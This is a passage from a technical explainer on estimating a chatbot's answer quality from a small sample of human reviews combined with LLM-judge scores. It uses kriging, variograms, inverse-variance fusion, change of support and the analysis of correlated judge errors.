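Those embeddings represent only the question. The chatbot team would also want to use the answer, and one experiment comes close by adding the model's written reasoning. Taking a weighted average of the question and reasoning embeddings lowered the error on six of seven datasets, and on StrategyQA the error fell from 0.128 to 0.071. Joining the two texts before embedding them raised the error on four of the seven, including the law questions, where it went from 0.080 to 0.272.

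Embeddings were more useful for finding failures than for estimating their rate. When the system used raw embeddings to look for questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash would get wrong, 48% of its choices on StrategyQA were failures, compared with 17.3% of random choices. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. The failures it found were less varied than those found by random choice, which matters for a team that wants to find every kind of failure.

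The system treats pass-or-fail scores as if they had Gaussian errors. The previous section's alternative, a hidden score with an S-shaped curve, did worse in a preliminary test, with an error of 0.165 on StrategyQA.

### When earlier models mislead

Score histories help only if the new model fails on roughly the same questions as the old ones. When it doesn't, using the history can make the estimate worse than using none, which researchers call negative transfer. The clearest case in the ProEval results is Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. On GSM8K, its score-history estimate was off by 0.298 when questions were chosen actively and by 0.323 when they were chosen at random. Random sampling without the history was off by only 0.063.

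To prevent this, ProEval groups models that make similar errors on other benchmarks and learns only from the new model's group. In 78 tests with 20 questions each, the mean error was 0.039, compared with 0.028 when using every other model. The median error was slightly lower with grouping, at 0.0125 against 0.0131, so the method usually worked but sometimes failed badly. Many of the failures came from groups with only one or two other models. When the system gave no estimate in the 17 cases with fewer than three other models, the mean error over the rest was 0.027.

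Other work on predicting benchmark scores has run into the same problem. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used the scores of 30 earlier models to choose 10% of a benchmark's questions and predict the full score. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, their best method had an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. When they trained it on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%, its error was 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample. The error changed much less when they took a random sample and used the earlier scores only as a correction, in the manner of prediction-powered inference. It was 2.4 points in the first test and 2.9 in the second.

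A chatbot team often faces the hard case, because it evaluates a new version when something has changed. There is no settled rule for choosing the earlier models. ProEval selects similar ones, while *Anchor Points* (2023) found that a diverse set from several model families generalised best. *Learning More from Less* (2026) found that when only a few earlier models are available, describing each question by its average score is more reliable than using the full list of scores.

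Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but in a narrower sense than an estimate from a random sample. Their theorem shows that it agrees on average with the estimate a user would get by knowing the true prior mean and covariance. This assumes that the new model's scores come from the same Gaussian process as the old models' scores. Gemma's results on GSM8K are an example of what can happen when that assumption is wrong. The theorem also assumes far more earlier models than scored questions, whereas the experiments had at most 15 other models and up to 20 questions. The accompanying error bound has N − t − 2 in a denominator, where N is the number of earlier models and t is the number of scored questions. With 15 models and 16 questions this is negative, so the bound doesn't apply.

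### Other tests of text embeddings

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared embeddings and score histories as ways to group similar questions on five benchmarks in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*. They scored one question from each group and predicted the rest with a neural network that plays the same role as a Gaussian process. Grouping by embedding did no better than choosing questions at random. With 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the errors were 0.020 for embedding groups, 0.018 for random choice and 0.014 for score-history groups. Neither kind of grouping was consistently best across the benchmarks, and score-history groups did badly when the new models came from different families.

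Of the five benchmarks, Chatbot Arena is the closest to human review because it uses people's votes between pairs of answers. On this benchmark, predicting the missing grades raised the error of a random sample from 0.036 to 0.052. This is weak evidence because it covers only 80 questions and six models, but it is a reason not to assume that results from exam questions carry over to human preferences.

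Gaussian processes on embeddings look better in a study of relevance. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression*, wanted to recommend hotels, restaurants and destinations in response to a written request. For each request, an LLM graded the relevance of 25 to 100 passages, such as reviews, and a Gaussian process predicted the relevance of the other passages, of which there were more than 100,000 in every dataset. They compared three covariance functions, also called kernels:

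dot product: k = v · v′

cosine: k = v · v′ / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖)

radial basis function (RBF): k = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The dot product makes the predicted grade a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so predicted relevance can only increase in one direction. The RBF kernel depends on the distance between embeddings, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. This kernel allows relevant passages to lie in several separate regions. For a request about family holidays, one region might contain passages about playgrounds and another might contain passages about hospitals.

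The RBF kernel outperformed the other two on all four datasets and with both grading LLMs. With 50 grades from GPT-4o on the travel-destination data, 43% of the top ten recommendations were relevant. Ranking by the LLM's grades alone gave 36%, as did ranking by embedding similarity. There were a few exceptions, mainly on the dataset with the fewest relevant items.

This gives the chatbot team a reason to prefer a kernel based on distance, but it doesn't show that the kernel will work as well for them. Relevance depends largely on a passage's topic, which is what embeddings represent best. The paracetamol answers share a topic and differ only in whether they are true. The study also used an LLM's grades and measured the order of recommendations, so it doesn't test whether the stated variances are right.

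### Checking a distance with a variogram

The team can test any of these distances by computing a variogram of its own reviews. *MC-GTA* (2024) notes that variograms also work in spaces with many dimensions. The team sorts the 19,900 pairs of reviewed answers by distance, divides them into ten groups of equal size and calculates γ for each group. Groups of equal size are safer than equal steps of distance because most pairs in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions are about equally far apart.

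If the distance works, the curve starts low and rises towards 0.16, but a low start could also be luck. Ordinary significance formulas don't apply to the pairs, because each answer appears in 199 of them. *ndscape* (2026), which maps classifier designs in two dimensions, handles a similar problem by keeping the positions fixed and randomly reassigning the values 999 times. It then counts how often the shuffled values show as strong a pattern as the real ones. The team can shuffle its 200 grades the same way. If fewer than 50 of the 999 shuffled curves start as low as the real one, the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

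A rising curve can reflect only differences between topics. In the earlier example of greetings and dose answers, the curve would rise because close pairs usually share a topic, but the distance may not help identify which dose answers are wrong. The team can repeat the check within each large topic, or on the residuals left after subtracting a prediction from each human grade. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) recommends looking for spatial patterns in such residuals before choosing a model that accounts for them. If the prediction is judge A's score, the check tests whether A's errors cluster, which may require a different distance from the one that suits quality.

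If the variogram is flat, close answers are no more alike in grade than distant ones. Kriging then predicts the overall average for every unreviewed answer, with the same variance, so it can't be used to decide which answers to review. The team should choose at random or use the judges' scores to guide the sample.

Before giving up on the distance, the team should check that its sample contained any close pairs, because with only 2% of the pool reviewed, most answers' nearest neighbours are unreviewed. The team could pick 20 reviewed answers and review the nearest neighbour of each. Grades would differ in about 6 of the 20 pairs if the answers were unrelated, and in 2 or 3 if they were nearly identical, using the 12% rate from the earlier example. Two or fewer differences would be good evidence that the distance works, because unrelated pairs would produce so few only about 2% of the time.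 But even a distance that finds nearly identical answers would produce so few only 56% of the time, so four or five differences would be largely inconclusive.

If reviewers' verdicts on nearest neighbours also differ as often as their verdicts on random pairs, the remaining check is to have a second person review some of the same answers. If two people's verdicts on the same answer differ almost as often as verdicts on two unrelated answers, the curve is flat because the reviews are inconsistent, and changing the distance measure will not fix it.

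## Combining graders with different noise and different units of judgment

So far, the kriging model has used only the 200 human reviews. The team also has 22,000 automated scores. Judges A and B each gave one score to every answer, and judge C gave one to every conversation. Data fusion treats the human reviews and automated scores as imperfect measurements of one hidden quantity and finds the values of that quantity that best explain them together. Here the hidden quantity is each answer's quality, the share of competent reviewers who would accept it.

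A plain average and a majority vote both give every grader the same weight, regardless of how noisy it is. Suppose one grader is right about 95% of answers and two others about 60%, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right only 82% of the time, so using the best grader alone would be better. Fusion accounts for the difference in accuracy. If the best grader fails an answer and the other two pass it, the majority vote passes it, but fusion gives only an 11% probability that the answer is good, assuming good and bad answers are equally common.

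A score can be a predictor in a regression without measuring quality, as long as it correlates with the human grade. An answer's length could be a useful predictor, but it would make no sense to average it with judge A's score.

### Weighting two graders by their noise

Suppose judges A and B are unbiased, so that each score equals the answer's quality plus a random error. A's errors have a variance of 0.04 and B's have a variance of 0.16, and the two are independent. If the team gives A's score a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w, the combined error has this variance:

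0.04w² + 0.16(1 − w)²

The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives 0.08w = 0.32(1 − w), or w = 0.8. In general, the best weight for each grader is proportional to one over its error variance:

weight of A = (1/τ_A²) / (1/τ_A² + 1/τ_B²)

variance of the estimate = 1 / (1/τ_A² + 1/τ_B²)

The weighted estimate has a variance of 1/(25 + 6.25) = 0.032. A plain average of the two scores has a variance of 0.05, which is worse than the 0.04 from A alone. Equal weights improve on the less noisy grader alone only if the noisier grader's variance is less than three times the other's. If A scores an answer 0.5 and B scores it 1.0, the weighted estimate is 0.6 and the plain average is 0.75.

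The team's knowledge of the pool is another source. If quality has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.10 across the pool, this source adds a precision of 1/0.10 = 10 to the 31.25 from the judges, which moves the estimate to about 0.65 and lowers its variance to 0.024.

Human reviews can be combined with the other grades in the same way. The pass-or-fail grades have a total variance of 0.16, of which 0.10 comes from real differences in quality, so the noise variance of a single review averages 0.06. A single review therefore measures quality less precisely than judge A's score. But a randomly chosen reviewer is unbiased by definition, whereas we only assume that A is unbiased.

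### Scores that cover several answers

Judge C scores whole conversations, so the team can't weight its scores against A's and B's directly. This is the change-of-support problem. *Spatial Latent Gaussian Modelling with Change of Support* (Chacón-Montalván, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a common shortcut: interpolate all the data to one kind of unit, then fit an ordinary model. An example would be copying C's score to each of the five answers in a conversation. The paper warns that this shortcut can bias the predictions and that it ignores the uncertainty the conversion adds.

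The alternative is to leave each score as it is and describe what it measures:

Z = HY + ε

Y lists the qualities of the 10,000 answers, Z lists all the measurements, and ε lists their errors. The matrix H has a row for each measurement and a column for each answer. Yoo, Zammit-Mangion and Chipeta (2020), in *Adaptive Spatial Sampling Design for Environmental Field Prediction using Low-Cost Sensing Technologies*, use this model to combine official air monitors, cheap sensors and the gridded output of an atmospheric model. For the five answers in one conversation, some of the rows would be:

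| Measurement | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's score for answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge B's score for answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human review of answer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge C's score | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Only the covariances in the kriging equations change. If K is the covariance matrix of the answers' qualities and R is the matrix of noise variances, the measurements have covariance HKHᵀ + R with each other and KHᵀ with the answers' qualities.

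A conversation with only two answers shows the effect. Let both qualities have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the only measurement be their average, with a noise variance of 0.25. Then:

variance of the true average = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.75

covariance of the average with one answer = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

prediction variance for one answer = 1 − 0.75² / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.4375

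If the team treated the average as a reading of that answer alone, the formula would give a variance of 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20. The prediction would be barely less accurate, with an actual mean squared error of 0.44. But the stated variance would be less than half of that, so a 95% interval would contain the true quality only about 81% of the time. A plan that sends the most uncertain answers to people would then skip these answers too often.

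The average also provides no information about which of the two answers is better. The variance of the difference between their qualities is 1 both before and after the measurement. Only a score or review of a single answer can reduce it.

With five answers the mistake is larger. If the answers' qualities again have pairwise correlations of 0.5, C's score leaves each answer with a variance of 0.58. If the qualities are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.91, so the score is almost useless for judging a single answer. Copying the score to all five answers also treats one reading's error as five independent errors. With correlations of 0.5, the copied scores would give the conversation's average quality a variance of 0.046, when the correct figure is 0.176.

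Mining engineers have the same problem with ore samples. Exploration drilling measures ore grades at intervals of a metre or less, but the holes are often hundreds of metres apart. Blastholes are much closer together, but each sample averages the ore over ten metres or more of depth. In *IntegralGP*, Chlingaryan, Melkumyan and Leung (2025) replace the covariance between two points with its average over the interval or block that each sample covers. In a simulated deposit, their method located the boundary between ore and waste with a typical error of 0.149, compared with 0.217 when they treated every sample as a point. The error in predicted grades near the boundary fell from 0.275 to 0.158. They designed the simulation to show the benefit, but they also tested the method at an open-pit iron mine, where it improved predictions for the layer below the one already drilled. In particular, it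 misclassified waste as high-grade ore less often.

### Fixed rank kriging

The chatbot team has 22,200 measurements, including the reviews. The heaviest computation in ordinary kriging would take about 1.8 trillion arithmetic steps, and the team would have to repeat it for every trial value of the covariance parameters. *FRK* (Zammit-Mangion and Cressie, 2017) presents software for fixed rank kriging, which needs less computation and which Yoo and colleagues also use.

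The method first divides the domain into small base units and treats the quantity as constant within each. On a map, the units are tiny grid cells. In the chatbot pool, each answer can be a unit, so the division loses no detail.

The next step is to describe the broad pattern of quality with r basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on chosen points. One common type, the bisquare function, has a height of (1 − d²/R²)² at distance d from its centre and is zero beyond the radius R. *A Case Study Competition Among Methods for Analyzing Large Spatial Data* (2017) used bumps of three sizes to capture patterns at different scales. The quality of answer i is then:

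Yᵢ = μᵢ + φ₁(i)η₁ + … + φᵣ(i)ηᵣ + ξᵢ

Here μᵢ is the mean, and φ₁(i) is the height of the first bump at answer i. The random coefficient η₁ determines how much that bump raises or lowers quality. The fine-scale term ξᵢ is independent across answers and covers differences too local for the bumps to capture.

The software estimates the parameters by expectation-maximization. It uses the current parameters and the data to calculate the likely values of the coefficients η and their uncertainty, then chooses new parameters that best fit those coefficients. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, which took about 30 rounds for 155 soil measurements from the banks of the river Meuse. Finally, it predicts the quality of each unit and can average the predictions over any group, such as a conversation.

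Fixed rank kriging scales well because the fine-scale terms of different units are uncorrelated, so only the r coefficients connect distant answers. An algebraic identity then lets us invert a table with r rows instead of one with 22,200. The fine-scale terms add only a small separate block for each conversation. The number of steps grows with the cube of r but only in proportion to the number of measurements. With 200 bumps, the main calculation takes roughly 900 million steps, about 2,000 times fewer than ordinary kriging.

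However, a few hundred bumps can't reproduce sharp local changes. In simulations by Zammit-Mangion and Cressie, the method used 819 bumps (basis functions) and sometimes predicted less accurately than another method that used more than 26,000. But its intervals contained the true values more reliably, because the other method had no fine-scale term. Without this term, the intervals are too narrow no matter how many bumps there are.

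The software places its bumps on a line, a plane or a sphere, whereas embeddings of model outputs have hundreds of dimensions, too many to cover with a grid. The team could group the answers into 200 clusters and centre a bump on each, but it would have to check the predictions against held-out reviews.

The other difficulty is that the fine-scale term, like the nugget, can reflect either real differences or measurement error. If a judge scores the 4 g and 14 g paracetamol answers very differently, the model can't separate a real difference in quality from an error by the judge. Zammit-Mangion and Cressie have the user decide which to assume, and the choice changes both the predictions and their variances. For the chatbot, human reviews of such pairs would provide some evidence about which assumption is right.

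### Melding or calibration

The observation model describes how quality produces scores. Yoo and colleagues contrast this approach, which air-pollution researchers call Bayesian melding, with statistical calibration, which predicts in the opposite direction:

melding: score = a + b × quality + error

calibration: human grade = c + d × score + remainder

With one judge and a correct melding model, melding and calibration give the same prediction. If the quality variance is 0.10 and judge A's noise variance is 0.04, melding moves the prediction by 0.10/0.14 = 0.71 for each unit of A's score. Calibration estimates the same slope by fitting a line to the reviewed answers. The two methods differ when the melding model is wrong. If A is six points too lenient, the fitted line corrects for this, but a melding model that assumes no bias carries the error into its predictions. The team could have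 the melding model estimate a and b as well, but such models soon have too many parameters.

Melding handles missing scores better than calibration because it can combine any mixture of scores, even if each grader has scored different outputs or different units. Calibration needs a score for every case it predicts, which is a problem for satellite data because clouds often hide the ground. But Yoo and colleagues cite two comparisons, by Berrocal and colleagues (2010) and Paciorek (2012), in which calibration had smaller prediction errors.

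Those comparisons concern air pollution, but the chatbot team also has good reasons to start with calibration. Every answer has scores from A and B, so there are no gaps. The team can add C's score as a third predictor, with the same value for all five answers in a conversation, and use the reviews to estimate its weight without assuming that the score is an average. Kriging can then predict the remainders if they are similar for nearby answers. Melding becomes more useful if some judges score only part of the pool, or if some people review whole conversations instead of single answers.

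### When a conversation's grade is not an average

Fuentes and Patterson distinguish among the unit people measure, the unit in which they define the quantity, and the unit for which they make a decision. All three may differ in an evaluation. Judge C scores conversations, the team defines quality for single answers, and the decision to release the chatbot may depend on the share of conversations without a serious error.

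Graders can also work with smaller or larger units than these. A fact-checking program might grade every claim in an answer, and a reviewer might grade a batch of 100 answers at once. The base unit must be the smallest unit that any grader scores, so if the team uses claim grades, Y must list claims. Each row of H then describes how a grade depends on those claims. If an answer's score is the share of its claims that are correct, the row for an answer with four claims has four entries of 1/4. A batch grade defined as the share of acceptable answers is also an average. If a grader counts the serious errors in a conversation, the grade is a total, and the row contains ones. Chacón-Montalván and colleagues allow for averages, totals and other weightings in this way.

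No such row can describe a rule under which one harmful answer fails the whole conversation. Suppose four answers are perfect and the fifth recommends a lethal dose. Their average quality is 0.8, but judge C correctly gives the conversation 0. With the pool's mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.10, correlations of 0.5 between answers, and a noise variance of 0.02 for C, a model that treats C's score as an average estimates a quality of 0.2 for every answer, including the four perfect ones.

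A model of the actual rule gives a very different result. Suppose each answer has an independent 20% chance of being unacceptable and a conversation passes only if all five are acceptable. About 67% of conversations then fail. A failure raises the chance that any particular answer is unacceptable from 20% to only about 30%, while a pass lowers it to zero. A pass therefore provides much more information about each answer than a failure, and a linear model with a fixed noise variance can't represent this difference.

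Even a rule based on the worst answer may not be enough. A chatbot can contradict itself or forget an allergy the user mentioned earlier, although each answer would be acceptable on its own. The model then needs a separate term for the quality of the whole conversation, which reviews of single answers can't measure.

Before paying for more reviews, the team can test whether C behaves like an average by comparing C's score for each of the 2,000 conversations with both the average and the lowest of judge A's five scores. Judge A also makes errors, so people should then review all five answers in a few conversations and grade each conversation as a whole. The most informative conversations are those with exactly one unacceptable answer, because an average would give about 0.8 and a strict rule would give 0.

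### BayesJudge

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fuses human and LLM ratings of pairs of responses, where each verdict either picks the better response or declares a tie. It estimates each grader's errors instead of assuming they are known, but it doesn't combine different units of judgment.

For each pair, the model has a hidden preference θ and a hidden tendency to tie. Each human rater has a table of probabilities that shows how often they report each verdict when another one is correct. Each LLM judge has a position bias β, which is a preference for whichever response comes first. The judge compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In the model, its log-odds of preferring the first response over the second are:

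original order: 2θ + 2β

reversed order: 2θ − 2β

If the log-odds are 3 and 1, then θ is 1 and β is 0.5. With only one order, the team couldn't separate θ from β. In practice the judges give verdicts instead of log-odds, so the model has to estimate their biases from many pairs. Some biases are large. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of 1,000 pairs, compared with 273 for GPT-4o-mini.

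Those pairs came from SummEval, a collection of news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated. Zhang and colleagues hid one person's verdicts at a time and predicted them from those of the other seven people and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the share of verdicts each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| People and LLM judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
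| LLM judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |

Adding the LLM judge to the human ratings greatly improved the predictions for experts but made the predictions for crowdworkers much worse. Average accuracy across all eight people fell from 59% to 51%.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues traced the change to the estimated tables of rater errors. They predicted verdicts from human ratings alone, but used the tables the model had learned with the LLM judge included. Accuracy was 67.0% for experts and 43.3% for crowdworkers, almost the same as for the full system. The LLM's verdicts tended to agree with the experts', which moved the model's estimates of the correct verdicts towards the experts' view and so lowered its estimates of the crowdworkers' reliability.

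Zhang and colleagues see the loss as a consequence of not letting the larger group determine the consensus. But the results also suggest that experts and crowdworkers were measuring different things, in which case no weighting of their ratings can estimate both. A team with this problem should decide whose judgment it wants to estimate before it combines the ratings. If it wants to estimate expert opinion, it can define quality by the experts' reviews and use the crowdworkers' ratings only as predictors.

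BayesJudge also did best on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. It predicted 71.3% of human verdicts correctly, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative. The test contained only about 120 verdicts, so its lead amounts to about five verdicts. On SummEval, the model's uncertainty about a pair had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the disagreement among the eight people. Some correlation is expected because the model's estimates already use those people's verdicts.

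### What the weights assume

Inverse-variance weights are best only if the team knows how noisy each grader is. If it swapped the variances of judges A and B, the formula would still give a variance of 0.032, but the actual variance would be 0.104. The team can't work out the noise from the scores alone, because their spread also includes real differences in quality. If A is unbiased, the average squared gap between its scores and the human grades on the reviewed answers is A's noise variance plus the noise variance of a review. If that average were 0.10 and the review noise variance were 0.06, A's noise variance would be 0.04. To find the review noise variance, the team needs two people to review some of the same answers.

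The 200 reviews may still leave a wide range of plausible values for the covariance parameters. *Iterative Posterior Inference for Bayesian Kriging* (Zhang, 2011) cites Warnes and Ripley's finding that the likelihood of these parameters is often nearly flat around its peak and can have several peaks. This is another reason to average over plausible parameters, as Handcock and Stein did.

Chlingaryan and colleagues didn't know how noisy the mine's existing block model was, so they set its noise by a rule. The rule gives the block model a high noise variance where the blasthole samples allow a confident prediction, and treats it as almost free of noise elsewhere. This preserves the geologists' knowledge in places without new samples. If we applied the same rule to chatbot answers, we would rely most on an automated judge in the parts of the pool where no person had checked it.

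A team that uses these weights also assumes that it has already removed each grader's bias. Yoo and colleagues similarly assume that their cheap sensors are calibrated. If A and B are both six points too lenient, every weighted average of their scores is six points too high. Over 10,000 answers the independent errors almost cancel, so the formula gives the pool average a standard error of about 0.2 points, even though the estimate is off by six. The team can estimate a constant bias from the average gap between scores and human grades in a random sample. A bias that varies across the pool is harder to remove.

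Finally, the graders' errors have to be independent given the answer's quality. Scores from A and B should be correlated, because both depend on quality, but A's errors should not help predict B's. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B would be zero, and the 0.8 and 0.2 weights would give a variance of 0.045, which is worse than using A alone.

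## What agreement and disagreement between graders show

Independent errors are also the basis of a common argument about which answers people should review:

1. Graders make their errors independently.
2. When graders disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong.
3. When they agree, they are probably right, because independent errors rarely coincide.
4. People should therefore review the answers on which graders disagree.

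Suppose the team turns the scores of judges A and B into pass or fail, and each judge is wrong about 10% of the answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1% of the pool, or 100 answers. They disagree on 1,800 answers and agree on 8,200, so only 1.2% of the shared verdicts are wrong. Leaving the shared verdicts unchecked would do little harm.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average that Kohli measured among nine LLM judges. The probability that both judges are wrong becomes:

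0.1 × 0.1 + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045

The judges are now both wrong about 450 answers and disagree on only 1,100. Their accuracy hasn't changed, but many more of their errors are in the part of the pool that nobody reviews.

The second premise doesn't depend on independence. If an answer has one correct grade and two judges give it different grades, at least one of them must be wrong. But the disagreement is evidence of a judge's error, not the chatbot's, and the reasoning fails if people disagree about the correct grade.

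### Why graders disagree

Two judges can disagree because of random noise, because they have different biases or read the rubric (the grading instructions) differently, or because people also disagree about the answer. Human review is not always the best remedy.

The team can measure noise by asking each judge about the same answers twice. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that A and B pass a particular answer, then:

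P(A and B differ) = ½ [P(two calls to A differ) + P(two calls to B differ)] + (p_A − p_B)²

The last term is the systematic part of the disagreement. Suppose A and B differ on 11% of the pool, two calls to A differ on 6%, and two calls to B differ on 10%. Noise then accounts for 8 of the 11 percentage points. Many of the disputed answers would be ones on which a judge's verdict varies between calls. A few more calls at one cent each would average out that noise and cost less than a human review.

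Calling the judges more times doesn't remove disagreement caused by their different biases. If judge A favours long answers and judge B doesn't, they will keep disagreeing about long answers, and human reviews can show which judge is right. Judges can also disagree because they interpret the rubric differently. If the rubric doesn't specify whether an answer about a drug must recommend seeing a doctor, both verdicts may be defensible, and the team should amend the rubric before paying for more reviews.

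*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than a million judgments that separated some of these causes. LLM judges chose the better of two responses, and the experiment varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the responses, with several identical calls for each combination. In one comparison of four judges, differences between identical calls made up 76% of the total variation for a Qwen model and 88% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest source was the order of the responses. Because the largest source differs between judges, the team has to test its own judges to find out why they disagree.

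To detect human disagreement, the team needs at least two people to review the same answer. Disagreement among LLM judges is a weak substitute. In Kohli's data, its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.30.

### Nine judges and a thousand items

Kohli tested the argument on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The most common of the 100 human labels for each pair counted as correct. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, and at least 80% of people chose the same label for only 179 of them. Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

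The table groups the items by how the judges voted. The numbers of wrong majorities and the last row follow from the published accuracies.

| Judges' votes | Items | Majority correct | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 29 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 38 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 49 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 51 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 62 |
| Split over three labels | 111 | 54% | 51 |

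Disagreement between graders clearly helps identify items the majority got wrong. The majority was wrong on 37% of disputed items and 9% of unanimous ones, and the disputed items contained 251 of the 280 wrong majorities. But 681 of the 1,000 items were disputed, so a team that could review only 2% would still have to choose among them, and the closest votes would be a good place to start.

Unanimous verdicts were wrong much more often than the argument implies. If the graders' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of these verdicts would have been wrong.

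All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 22 of the 51, the judges were split between the two wrong labels, so a policy of reviewing disputed items would include them. On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong label. The policy would never select these items, whatever the budget, because they have the same 9–0 vote as the 290 items that every judge got right. After people had reviewed all 681 disputed items, 2.9% of the labels would still be wrong, and the team would have no sign of these errors. With pass-or-fail grades, there is only one wrong verdict, so the judges are unanimous whenever they are all wrong.

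Some of these shared errors are close to matters of opinion. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people were most divided, and on average 35% of people had chosen the judges' wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 clearest items, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones, compared with 2.18 on the full set. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the output barely changed the figure. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

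Most of those judges are now old models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, if two judges were each wrong 8% of the time, each would repeat about 60% of the other's errors. More accurate judges make fewer errors, but their disagreements may reveal a smaller share of those errors.

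### What the effective number measures

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* built ten judges from five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt. Together, the ten were worth 3.51 independent judges. This loss of independence matters for statistical tests. With 100 pairs from one category, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of repeated samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

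A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. On the 400 pairs, a mixed panel of six commercial and five open-weight judges was worth 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.41 for the three newer judges above, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5% versus 93.3%). On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate. The study also included a constructed case in which errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the verdicts backed by at least three quarters of the judges were still correct.

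*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* shows that a panel's effective size depends on what the team wants from it. The study used 32 judges and three sets of 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes when measured by its errors against the most common human label. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people for estimating how people's opinions were distributed. Its effective size was 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the variety of its errors.

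A single item shows why the targets differ. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. If we use m randomly chosen people to estimate these shares, the expected squared error, summed over the three labels, is:

(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

If all 32 judges choose the most common label, their majority vote is correct. But their votes estimate the share of people choosing each label with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Asking one person gives an expected squared error of 0.54, so the panel is about as accurate as asking two people (0.54/0.26 ≈ 2.1). The panel would suit a team that wants a single verdict, but not one that wants to know how many users might object.

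The measure of variety can't show by itself whether a panel is accurate, because it counts the panel's different patterns of error but ignores how large the errors are and whether they cancel out. Adding judges would also do little to improve the estimate of how opinions are distributed. If the study's trend continued, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

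### Asking one judge repeatedly

Repeated calls to one judge reduce only the noise between calls. If a judge's score for an answer has a steady error b and a call noise with variance σ², the average of m calls has this mean squared error:

b² + σ²/m

In the previous section, Judge A's errors had a variance of 0.04. Suppose 0.01 of this is call noise and the rest comes from errors that A repeats on every call, such as missing the extra digit in a drug dose. Averaging ten calls per answer would lower the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.031, at an extra cost of $900 for the pool. No number of calls would bring it below 0.03, because averaging doesn't remove the repeated errors.

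The saving is larger if the team concentrates calls where a judge's scores vary most. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives the next call to the answer with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for that answer and n is the number of calls so far. It needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different costs and noise. But the original method assumes a judge's errors average to zero, so it estimates the judge's average score, which may differ from the human average.

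Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments from a single model leaves much of the model's error in place, because the votes tend to be wrong on the same items. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this kind of voting on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons. The correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, so five votes were worth only 1.0 to 1.4 independent ones.

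The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This model was right less than half the time, so even independent votes wouldn't have helped it. The predictions for all the single-model juries are better evidence. Those that assumed independence missed the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and allowing for the correlation reduced this to 0.8.

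Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, can remove most of the noise without extra calls. But it also hides the effect of the prompt's wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0, the share of identical calls that disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while their measure of variation between wordings rose nearly fivefold.

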